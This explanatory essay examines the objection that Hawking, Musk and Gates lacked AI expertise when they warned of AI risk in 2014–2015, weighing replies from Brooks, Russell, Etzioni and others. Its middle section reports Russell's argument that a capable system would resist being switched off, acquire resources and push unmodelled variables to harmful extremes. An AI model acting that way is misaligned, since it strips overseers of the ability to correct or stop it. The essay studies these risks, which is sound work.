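# The objection that Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI experts

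## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and what the objection to them claimed

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Tesla and SpaceX head Elon Musk, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger humanity. Several AI researchers and journalists answered that none of the three worked in AI. This is the credentials objection, which holds that a warning about AI deserves little or no weight if the speaker does not work in the field. It divides people into insiders, who research AI or build AI systems, and outsiders, who made their names at something else.

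Narrow AI means a system for one task or a small range of tasks, such as a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The AI products of 2014 were all narrow. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, could do most intellectual work about as well as people. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

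### What the three men said

The earliest warning was *Stephen Hawking*, an article in the Independent on 1 May 2014 that used the film *Transcendence* as its starting point. It came from Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, though the headline named only Hawking. They wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. They reasoned that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain does. A machine with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve its own design, a possibility that the mathematician Irving Good had described in 1965. They argued that who controls AI matters in the short term, but that in the long term it matters whether anybody can control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside four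 non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

Musk came next, and he came back to the subject several times. On 17 June he told the television channel CNBC that he worried about a future like that of the *Terminator* films, as Weiss reported in *Elon Musk* (2014). Over the first weekend of August he posted two messages on Twitter, which Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reprinted. One recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The other voiced the hope that humanity was not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the real system.)

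Musk's best-known remarks date from 24 October 2014, when he took questions at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he said of artificial intelligence that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He leaned towards some national or international regulation, and he compared AI developers to a man who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Later reports tended to omit that he was guessing and had said "probably".

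In November Musk posted a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish essays, that disappeared within minutes. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* preserved the text. Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was five years away, ten at most, and specified that he did not mean narrow AI. He also anticipated the objection about credentials, writing, "This is not a case of crying wolf about something I don't understand." IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople confirmed he had written the comment but said he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder. It is therefore fair to treat the comment as a sign of what he believed, but a little less fair to treat it as a considered public forecast.

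On 2 December 2014, Hawking gave his most quoted warning, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a BBC interviewer's question about the new version of the system he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reports his reasoning that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He thought the primitive AI of the day was very useful.

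By the end of January 2015, Hawking, Musk and more than 100 scientists and researchers had signed an open letter, described by HuffPost UK, on the possible dangers of AI. Musk had also given $10 million for AI safety research. On 28 January, Gates wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reproduced his reply. He expected machines to take over many jobs before they became superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he wrote, machine intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He said he agreed with Musk.

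Gates did not agree with Musk about timing. Musk's deleted comment gave a timeframe of five years, or ten at most, while Gates spoke of decades. Hawking gave the BBC no date. Many replies to the warnings pointed to how little the AI of 2014 could do. This is a strong argument against Musk's five-year timeframe but a much weaker one against Gates, who expected a long period of useful machines that fell short of superintelligence.

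The dates suggest that, of the three warnings, only Musk's could have come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Musk had read it before its American release on 1 September 2014, according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). But he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted, and he had voiced the worry on CNBC before he praised either book on Twitter. Gates said he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence* in March 2015, two months after his Reddit answer, in a public conversation with Musk summarised in CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence*. Hawking's article with Russell appeared before the book did. It credits Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and mentions Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute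 only in a list of places doing serious work. The book did give the debate much of its vocabulary, and by 2015 both Musk and Gates had endorsed it. The Future of Humanity Institute printed their endorsements on its page for the book, beside one from Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, who wrote that "every intelligent person should read it".

### What each of them knew about AI

Hawking directed research in applied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge and was known for his work on gravity and black holes. He had no record of research in AI. He did use it everyday in his speech system, which Intel had built and for which the British company SwiftKey had supplied software that learned his habits and suggested his next word. But using a word predictor teaches very little about whether machines could outgrow human control. He had a better claim to a hearing because of the people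 he worked with. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He, Hawking and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when the article appeared.

Musk knew the field as an investor. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, traces his involvement to a 2012 conference where he met Demis Hassabis, an AI researcher and co-founder of the London company DeepMind. Musk explained that he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness would survive a war or an asteroid strike on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Soon afterwards, Musk put $5 million into DeepMind as a way of monitoring it.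 He gave much the same reason in 2014, when he told CNBC that he was not after a return: "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." He also joined Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, which hoped to build software that thinks like a person. By the autumn of 2014 he too had joined the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, according to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*.

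If Isaacson's account is right, Musk, the most famous outsider in the debate, got his fear of AI from someone in the field. That doesn't show whether he could judge the danger himself. In the Edge comment, he based his authority on access, claiming that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast the field was moving. An investor may well see results before the public does, but he also hears about them from founders who have good reason to make progress sound fast. By November 2014, when Musk made the comment, Google had owned DeepMind for most of a year.

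Later testimony suggests that Musk's technical judgment was poor. Musk co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015, and its president, Greg Brockman, told a federal court in 2026 that Musk had called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and had told its developers that "kids on the internet could do a better job of it" (Bloomberg Law, *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI*, 2026). This evidence carries less weight because Brockman was a defendant in a suit that Musk had brought, and because the episode came some years after the warnings. It does suggest that Musk had not become an AI researcher himself by being close to researchers.

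Gates is the hardest of the three to classify as an expert or a non-expert. He had spent his working life in software, and in the same Reddit session he said that if Microsoft had failed "I would probably be a researcher on AI". According to Business Insider's *BILL GATES*, he had worried when he founded the company that he would miss the chance to do basic work in the field, and he did. But Microsoft went on to build a research division that had about 1,000 scientists and engineers in early 2015. Trusted Reviews' *Microsoft* reports that its chief, Eric Horvitz, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, estimated that the division devoted over a quarter of its attention and resources to AI. It also reports that he took the opposite view to Gates on the danger. Horvitz acknowledged that people worried about losing control of some kinds of intelligence, but said,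 "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

The objection was therefore right that none of the three did AI research or built AI systems when he gave his warning. Still, one insider had signed Hawking's article and another, by Isaacson's account, had given Musk the idea. That the three were not AI experts is also only a premise, and what follows from it depends on which of four quite different claims the critic has in mind.

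### Four claims in one objection

The testimony claim is that an outsider's word on AI is no evidence. Hawking studies black holes, for example, so his fear of AI gives nobody else a reason to fear it. If this is right, we should think the danger exactly as likely as we did before he spoke. The claim is strongest against a speaker who offers little besides his own authority, as Gates did in his few lines on Reddit. It is weaker against the article in *The Independent*, which sets out an argument that readers can examine for themselves and also carries Russell's name. Testing the claim means asking when a listener can reasonably learn from a non-expert, whether the speaker was passing on what experts had told him, and whether AI research makes people experts on the future of AI at all.

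Critics who make the error claim say something more definite, that outsiders make particular mistakes about AI that insiders would not make. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contains an example, the remark that only "a science fiction writer, or someone who isn't a computer scientist" could imagine human-level intelligence suddenly solving itself. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had developed a claim of this kind at length in a November 2014 essay. To support such a claim, a critic must find the mistake in what Hawking, Musk or Gates said, show that it is a mistake, and show that people in the field avoid it. Runaway self-improvement, the idea that critics most often attribute to ignorance, is in the article signed by Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook. If the idea is a mistake, lack of credentials cannot fully explain it.

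The majority claim is that the people who do know the field disagree with the warning. The same magazine article said that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence. This claim does count against the danger itself, because it treats the researchers' lack of worry as evidence that there is little to fear. Establishing it takes surveys with a known sample, a known response rate and carefully worded questions, not quotations from a few researchers. The wording matters because a researcher can be optimistic and still see a serious risk. The BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, as an optimistic contrast to Hawking, and he did expect people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he also expected full AI within the next few decades, and said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people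 would help them, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. A poll could put him on either side, depending on whether it asked how he felt about AI or how likely he thought each outcome was. Even a solid majority would settle little unless AI researchers are good at predicting where their field is going, which their past forecasts can help to show.

The attention claim is that fame wins outsiders a hearing that their knowledge does not merit, with bad effects. *Popular Science* complained that Musk and Gates had "the cash and the clout". This claim is about how the warnings affected public debate, so someone could make it while agreeing with the warnings themselves. A physicist who happened to be right about AI might still crowd out researchers who knew more, or draw attention away from the job losses and autonomous weapons that Hawking and his co-authors listed as nearer problems. One can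 measure these effects, at least roughly, by looking at whom newspapers quoted, which risks they covered before and after the famous names arrived, and how public opinion and research funding changed. Musk's $10 million is another effect, but whether it was a harm or a benefit depends on whether the research was worth doing.

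## Rodney Brooks's essay of November 2014 and the replies to it

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out the error claim at length in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, which he posted on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics, on 10 November 2014. The robotics site Robohub reprinted it the next day. Brooks was an insider who had run the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. That week, the technology site Motherboard contrasted the essay with the warnings of Musk and Hawking.

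Brooks's essay can only partly have been an answer to Hawking, Musk and Gates. Hawking had signed the article in the *Independent* in May, but he gave his BBC interview three weeks after the essay, and Gates did not comment until January. Brooks named none of the three. He wrote of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", which fits Musk, who had spoken at MIT seventeen days earlier, but hardly fits Hawking, a Cambridge physicist.

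That phrase is the essay's only reference to the speakers' credentials. Brooks attributed the worry to "fundamental misunderstandings" of what recent progress in AI meant and of how far away a machine with intentions of its own still was. He spent the rest of the essay explaining these misunderstandings, and a reader could weigh most of his reasons without knowing who wrote them. He even cited a finding that works against the testimony claim. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had compared past predictions of human-level AI and found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. If they were right, Brooks's unsupported opinion about timing was no more reliable than Musk's.

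### Cats, Roombas and Baxter

Brooks began with deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large sets of examples. He accepted that there had been real progress, and that a machine could now tell whether a picture had a cat in it or detect from a rising temperature that something in a jet engine was about to fail. But he thought a program that sorts pictures has very little idea what a cat is. It doesn't grasp that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it can't explain how it knows something or work out what would follow if it were wrong. Deep learning also gives a machine no "intent" or overarching goals, and Brooks thought a malevolent AI would need all of this.

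He then described two robots his own companies had built. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer pick up the sound of dirt. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, which even a sheep does not do, and it has no concept of a house. Baxter, the industrial robot that Rethink sold, backs off when it hits someone and abandons a movement if it has dropped the part it was holding. But nothing in its software connects the person in its way with the person who trained it.

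Brooks said that nobody was really trying to give such a robot the kind of broad knowledge that IBM's Watson system had. Researchers had known for decades about the difficulty, called the symbol grounding problem, that a program can handle the word "dirt" with nothing to tie the word to actual dirt. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences. Brooks called the effort heroic, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it.

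Rob Bensinger answered Brooks in January 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, he praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the AI of the day but thought that Brooks had barely addressed the arguments of Bostrom, Russell or Hawking. Bensinger attributed this to three misconceptions, one of which is that people who worry about human-level AI must be worrying about narrow AI. He wrote that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world. Bostrom's institute studied technologies on a timescale of centuries, so Bostrom was unlikely to lose interest in an important one because it was fifty years off.

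Brooks described the machines of 2014 accurately, and his description is a good answer to anyone who thought they were close to becoming dangerous. It counts against Musk's deleted comment, which gave a timeframe of five to ten years, but not against Hawking and his co-authors, who said they were writing about the long term. The passage has not held up as an account of what deep learning could ever do. Programs built with deep learning now explain their answers and work through hypothetical cases, whatever one thinks they understand.

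The Roomba example also assumes that a machine has to know about people before it can do them much harm. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on the control of advanced AI, Russell discusses the algorithms that choose what people see on social media to get more clicks. They cannot reason about human behaviour and do not know, in any meaningful sense, that humans exist, yet they affect what a great many people read. Russell does expect machines with a better grasp of human psychology to steer people much more easily, so Brooks was right that understanding matters to how much a machine can do, but a lack of it does not make a machine harmless.

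### Landing on a branch

Brooks next addressed the forecasts of human-level AI that some futurists had based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He replied with an example from aviation. People had been flying winged machines for well over a century, but Russ Tedrake and others at MIT had only very recently got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Faster computers helped, but mathematical work on the equations of flight and on stall, when a wing loses its lift, made the difference. Brooks thought more computation was just as unlikely to "magically" produce a machine that understands the world.

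Bensinger called this "an entirely correct point" but denied that it counted against Bostrom. It counts against Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who reasoned from exponential growth in technology to human-level machines by about 2029. Bostrom did not reason this way, and he thought that AI researchers surveyed in 2013 had given too little probability to a late arrival. Bensinger therefore also listed as a misconception the idea that anyone who worries about human-level AI must be confident that it is near. Bostrom did expect human-level AI to improve itself quickly into superintelligence, but one can hold that view with no idea when the first human-level machine will arrive.

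The perched landing shows that computing power alone may not be enough, but it shows less about how long the remaining work will take. A machine can be powerful and dangerous while still failing at something an animal finds easy. Aircraft flew faster than birds, carried heavier loads and dropped bombs on cities decades before any of them could perch.

Brooks himself gave a reason for caution a few weeks later, in his answer to the 2015 annual question of the website Edge. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*, Brooks (2015) wrote that programs were labelling images much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years before. He also recalled that many researchers had been sure that backpropagation, the thirty-year-old training method behind deep learning, had no future. "They were wrong," he wrote, although he added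 that it would have been no surprise had they been right. He credited the improvement to new scientific ideas as well as to computing power and data, which fits his point about perching. But people inside the field had still failed to foresee the biggest advance of the decade.

Brooks also argued in the 2014 essay that brains may not be computers. Scientists first used brains as a metaphor for computers, he wrote, and then began to treat brains as computers. He wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain produce all of the worm's behaviour before he would believe in simulating a human cortex within fifty years. In his 2018 essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brooks noted that researchers still could not do this for the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and they had mapped all the connections between them. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects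 human-level AI to come from copying the brain. Bensinger replied that it may not come that way. He argued that the brain is a physical system, whether or not one calls what it does computation, and that other physical systems may be able to plan and predict consequences without resembling it.

### Danger without malice

Brooks wrote that a successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, "dexterous hands and/or other tools" with which it could out-manipulate people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them. He judged each of these to be much harder than getting an aircraft to land on a branch.

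The most important reply came from Russell, four days after the essay. Both men had contributed to *The Myth Of AI*, a discussion Edge had just published, and Russell wrote his part, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), as an answer to the sceptics. He agreed that many arguments for worry were bad, including those that relied on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. His own concern was with "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality is measured by a utility function, the designer's formula for which outcomes the machine should prefer. Russell saw two difficulties. The formula may not match what people value, which is very hard to write down, and any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

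He gave a mathematical reason. The state of the world depends on *n* variables, and the machine's objective includes only *k* of them. Changes to the other *n* − *k* variables don't count against the machine, so if pushing one of them to an extreme would improve its result even slightly, it will do so, and that variable may be something people care about. *Human Compatible* gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes the order literally, it will drive at 180 miles an hour. If it is also told to keep to the speed limit, it will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through the traffic, because its objective doesn't include the passenger's comfort.

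Self-preservation follows in the same way. A machine that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off first, so it has a reason to stop them even without a survival instinct. Bensinger made the point with chess, arguing that someone whose life depended on beating Deep Blue, the computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, would want to know how well it played and would not much care whether it wanted to win.

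By Russell's argument, an AI could be dangerous without the malice on Brooks's list. It would also not need the "intent" that Brooks said deep learning could not supply, if intent means something like a human will. But it would still need understanding. Russell was talking about a "sufficiently capable" system, and a system that could outmanoeuvre humanity would have to know a great deal about the world and about people. Brooks could fairly say that nobody in 2014 knew how to build one.

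The dexterity requirement on Brooks's list is more doubtful. Russell pointed out that a capable decision-maker with internet access could reach billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure. Bensinger recalled a 2012 accident, involving no robot hands, in which faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and lost the firm $440 million in forty-five minutes. Brooks did write "and/or other tools", which could cover software, but then the requirement is no longer obviously hard to meet. He still doubts that robots will soon have useful hands. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt Roomba maker iRobot*, reported that he dismisses Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants as "pure fantasy thinking". He may well be right about that, but it doesn't tell us much about AI that works through computers.

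Brooks later made a better objection, which Russell quotes in *Human Compatible*. Brooks thought it impossible that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans had set "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them. Russell answered that the program might understand the problems perfectly well but have no reason to avoid them if its objective did not include them. This is logically correct, because knowing that people dislike something does not in itself provide a reason to avoid it. But one can also read Brooks as predicting that engineers who can build a machine with so much understanding will also have made it use that understanding when it follows instructions. Russell partly agrees. He finds "useful clues" in what Brooks says, and proposes that designers build machines that care about human preferences and know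 that they are unsure what those preferences are. The remaining dispute is whether such a machine would come about in the ordinary course of development or only through deliberate work on the problem.

It is harder to say whether the outsiders had made the mistake that Brooks was correcting. Musk had talked about the *Terminator* films and about summoning a demon, which could reasonably have made listeners think of evil machines. The article that Hawking signed was about control, and its argument did not depend on malice. Nor did people divide by profession over whether the danger required malice. John Searle, a philosopher and so an outsider, shared Brooks's assumption that it did. In his review of Bostrom's book, he argued that machines without consciousness could have no real malicious motives and that the danger was therefore unreal. Russell, an insider, argued against that assumption.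 On this point the error claim fails as a claim about outsiders, whether or not Brooks's own argument is right.

### From "nobody knows" to "centuries"

Brooks concluded that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries, and that it was a mistake to worry about it arriving in the next few hundred years. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. In the same essay he called the timescale of AI "a completely open question", and said the lesson of Armstrong and Sotala's study was that "no one knows, they just guess".

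In a comment that Bensinger quotes, Sotala called it "slightly curious" that Brooks said everyone was guessing and then made a confident statement of his own in the very next paragraph. Sotala drew a different conclusion from his own paper, that human-level AI might come soon or a long time from now and "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction". Bensinger added that reversing an unreliable forecaster's predictions does not make them reliable. After so many failures, a well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would fly a heavier-than-air machine within sixty years, but no grounds for saying that it was centuries away. Bensinger acknowledged that people thinking about AI might instead be in the position of someone in 1750.

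The charge of inconsistency is a little unfair to Brooks. He based his estimate of "centuries" on a list of unsolved problems, some of them decades old, and a career's experience of how slowly such problems are solved, as well as on the record of failed predictions. That was a decent reason to think in 2014 that human-level AI was not coming soon. It did not justify "centuries", because nobody knew how many more ideas were needed or how quickly they would come.

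Russell's title refers to a case in which an expert got this badly wrong. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell remarked that the gap between an expert's "impossible" and the idea that makes the thing possible may be hours and not, "as Rod Brooks suggests", centuries. This is only one case, though, and Russell chose it with hindsight. Szilard also did not demonstrate the fission reaction with uranium until March 1939. And since he was a physicist too, the story is a warning against confident dismissals by experts but gives no special support to outsiders.

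Even a correct forecast that human-level AI was centuries away would not quite have justified Brooks's advice to "relax". Bensinger expected safe human-level AI to be harder to build than human-level AI in general, as security usually lags behind capability in computing. If the unsafe kind was 200 years away and the safe kind 250, the long wait would be little comfort. One could reply that nobody can do useful safety work on a machine whose design is unknown. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people share MIRI's concerns, were divided on this in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*. One agreed with most of what Brooks said and thought safety research "probably mostly premature". Another also expected human-level AI to be far off but rejected the call to relax, because some of the work did not depend on knowing which approach would succeed. The second reader's answer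 seems better. It does not justify alarm, but it supports a modest research effort, which is roughly what Hawking and his co-authors had asked for.

### What Brooks, Pratt and Brady said in 2017

Brooks made the credentials objection outright two and a half years later. On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened civilisation and that governments should regulate it. According to The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017), he based this on his "exposure to the most cutting edge AI", and he complained that people would not react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". Two days later, his speech came up at a robotics conference held at MIT by the technology news site TechCrunch.

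According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Brooks told the audience that the people who give such warnings "share a common thread" in that they do not work in AI. In an interview with TechCrunch, which the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* reproduces at length, he gave Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as examples and said that those who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work "through product level".

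Brooks also explained why he thought outsiders, "including Elon", go wrong. When a person does something very well, we can usually infer a wider competence, but he thought people wrongly make the same inference about machines. In his view, they had watched AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, beat champions at the board game Go and concluded that it could do just about anything. He had made this argument more fully in his 2015 Edge essay. A person who can say that a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy also knows how a baby is put together and where to hold one, but a program that produces the same caption may have only scattered cues, such as patches that look like an eye and a foot. A collage of body parts could therefore fool it.

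This is the best part of Brooks's case, because it describes a particular mistake and explains why people without experience of AI would be prone to it. It is less convincing as an explanation of the famous warnings. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion in 2016, so it cannot have caused fears that people voiced in 2014. Hawking and his co-authors had argued from physics and self-improvement, and their case did not depend on any one impressive performance. Musk is more likely to have made the mistake, since he kept appealing to what he had seen inside AI companies. The warnings also did not come only from people outside the field, since Russell, an AI researcher, had been giving them since 2014.

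TechCrunch's interviewer pointed out a weakness in Brooks's argument, which was that Musk was saying AI was going to be so smart, not that it already was. Brooks responded by talking about regulation. He said a rule that doesn't change what somebody does now applies to nothing, and questioned what such a rule would be for. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked. He suggested regulating self-driving Teslas instead. This is a fair challenge to a call for regulation that does not say what to regulate, but it does not answer the warning about future machines.

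Two other roboticists backed Brooks at the event. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, was more troubled by the needless stoking of fears about a dystopian future, and said, "That's not what is really going on." He had made a similar point while at DARPA, the American military's research agency, when he said that people should fear smartphones, and those who can get into them, more than killer robots, according to The Robot Report. His complaint belongs to the attention claim because it concerns the warnings' effect on the public. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Brady may be right, but *Axios* reports no argument for his view, and Russell and Brooks had been arguing about whether people will stay in charge. Without a reason, accepting the remark means trusting Brady because of his position, which is the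 kind of trust the three men had refused to give Musk.

Brooks kept making the point about credentials. In a lecture at Oxford, Brooks (2018) again brought up Hawking, Rees and Musk, along with a physics professor at MIT who, he said, had never given a talk there on AI or computer science. He then wondered aloud whether he was "just a grumpy old guy" and being unfair, and tried to work out what it would take to get to superintelligence.

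### Brooks by his own standard

In 1987 Brooks co-founded one of the main journals of computer vision, the study of how to make machines interpret images. He also helped to start two research communities, on artificial life and on simulated animal behaviour. He developed an approach to robotics that engineers have used in millions of household robots and in bomb-disposal machines. When he said that a robot that works in a demonstration may be years away from one that works in a kitchen, he was drawing on experience that Musk did not have in 2014.

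The warnings were mostly about what software might become, not about robots, and by 2014 that meant above all how far machine learning would go. Brooks knew the subject better than any physicist, since deep learning had just transformed computer vision, but he was not known for it, and his examples in the essay came largely from machines with wheels, arms or wings. One LessWrong commenter remarked that he seemed to extrapolate his own specialty into the future. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. Whether Brooks did this depends on how finely one divides the field. If AI is one field, he was an expert in it and Musk was not, but Brooks was also partly outside his specialty if the relevant field is deep learning or the control of machines cleverer than people. The radio station WBUR blurred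 the difference between these fields in *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016), when it introduced him as the best person to talk to about robots and then promised his view of why Hawking and Musk were wrong.

Brooks also had a commercial interest in robots. His essay first appeared on the website of the company that made Baxter, and it ends with the prospect of robots in homes, shops, farms and hospitals. A *Boston Magazine* profile that autumn, excerpted in MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014), described him "proselytizing" for the robot revolution and warning that there might not be enough robots to go around. *Motherboard* thought his case against Musk was excellent but found it ironic that he told people to relax while developing a machine that could take their jobs. Bensinger had a stake too, since he worked for an institute that existed because of the danger he argued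 was real.

None of this refutes Brooks's essay. His commercial interests don't weaken his point about computing power, and his expertise doesn't make his "centuries" claim any better supported. His interests and specialty matter only where he asks to be believed because of who he is, which he hardly did in 2014 but did openly in 2017. His career also could not teach him what the other side had argued. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), published a week after the essay, suggested that some participants in the Edge discussion had probably not yet had time to read *Superintelligence*.

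## How other researchers and journalists used the objection

Other AI researchers soon added their own arguments to Brooks's. In December 2014 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, published an essay that named both Musk and Hawking. The Dragon's Tales blog post *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reprints much of it. Etzioni asked why he, "an active researcher in the field for over 20 years", was not afraid. That was his only appeal to credentials, and the rest of the essay is a version of the error claim.

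Etzioni thought people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. He compared the idea that a clever computer will form its own goals and pursue them against us to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. A computer virus acts on its own but isn't intelligent. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it had "zero autonomy" and no wish to try another quiz.

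Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, and anyone who thought a program must acquire a will once it gets clever enough was mistaken. But one machine can have both, and companies have a reason to build such machines because people want programs that reason well and programs that work without supervision. The danger Russell described also doesn't require a machine to invent its own goals.

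Etzioni also wrote that "full artificial intelligence" within twenty-five years was "far less likely" than an asteroid annihilating us. Asteroids as big as the one that killed off the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of such a strike in any twenty-five years is about one in four million. Nobody in 2014 had grounds for that much confidence about AI. Etzioni may have meant the comparison as a figure of speech, but a reader who took it seriously because an insider had written it would have been badly misled.

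He later moved to the majority claim. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, he said that AI systems were too limited to justify spending so much time on superintelligence. Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that he said Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". He had already surveyed researchers himself by then.

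Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote an opinion piece for Live Science in January 2015. Polhemus (2015) reported in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* that Littman called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction". Littman too argued about substance, testing the idea of "runaway intelligence" against Moore's law and NP-completeness, a result from the theory of computation.

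NP-complete problems are a large family of puzzles, such as fitting a complicated timetable together, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the puzzle grows. With the methods of 2015, each extra class or room could multiply the work, so a computer twice as fast could manage a timetable only slightly bigger. If intelligence depends on solving problems like this, even exponential growth in computing power produces only slow growth in ability, and a machine that redesigns itself will run into the same difficulty. This is a serious objection to Hawking's picture of a machine that improves itself ever faster. But people face the difficulty too, and they settle for timetables that are good enough. A machine could do the same and still be far better than we are. The theory limits how quickly anyone can find perfect answers, but we can't infer from it how far a machine could surpass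 human ability without them.

Bart Selman of Cornell made a similar point that does bear on credentials. He said that people with twenty or thirty years in the area "know this problem of complexity and scaling a little better" than newcomers do. Newcomers see that a program could do something in principle, given unlimited resources, and assume that more resources will make it work in practice. Like Brooks in his remarks about AlphaGo, Selman identified a mistake and explained why experience would protect someone from it. But he still considered the question open. He wanted "a few people" to work on it, and in 2018 he told Metz that researchers were creating very powerful systems and "we cannot understand their impact".

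### The *Popular Science* articles

Selman had been talking to Erik Sofge, a journalist who made the credentials objection twice in *Popular Science* in January 2015. In the first article, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, Sofge attacked reporters who kept quoting "the same non-AI researchers", meaning Musk and Hawking, on "a subject that is neither of their specialties". He was mainly making the attention claim. He acknowledged that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence but, without citing a survey, put them in "the extreme minority".

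In the second article, which was about Gates, Sofge left this minority out and wrote that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried. He had interviewed Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, along with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. LeCun and Bengio were two of the pioneers of deep learning. Sofge said he had chosen his interviewees for their work on machine learning, regardless of opinions they had already published, and had run their answers with little editing.

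That is a fair way to choose people to interview, but four interviews can't establish what most AI researchers thought. If 30 per cent of AI researchers had been seriously worried, there would still have been about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴) that four picked at random would all be unworried. Sofge's sample was not random, and it included two founders of the same company.

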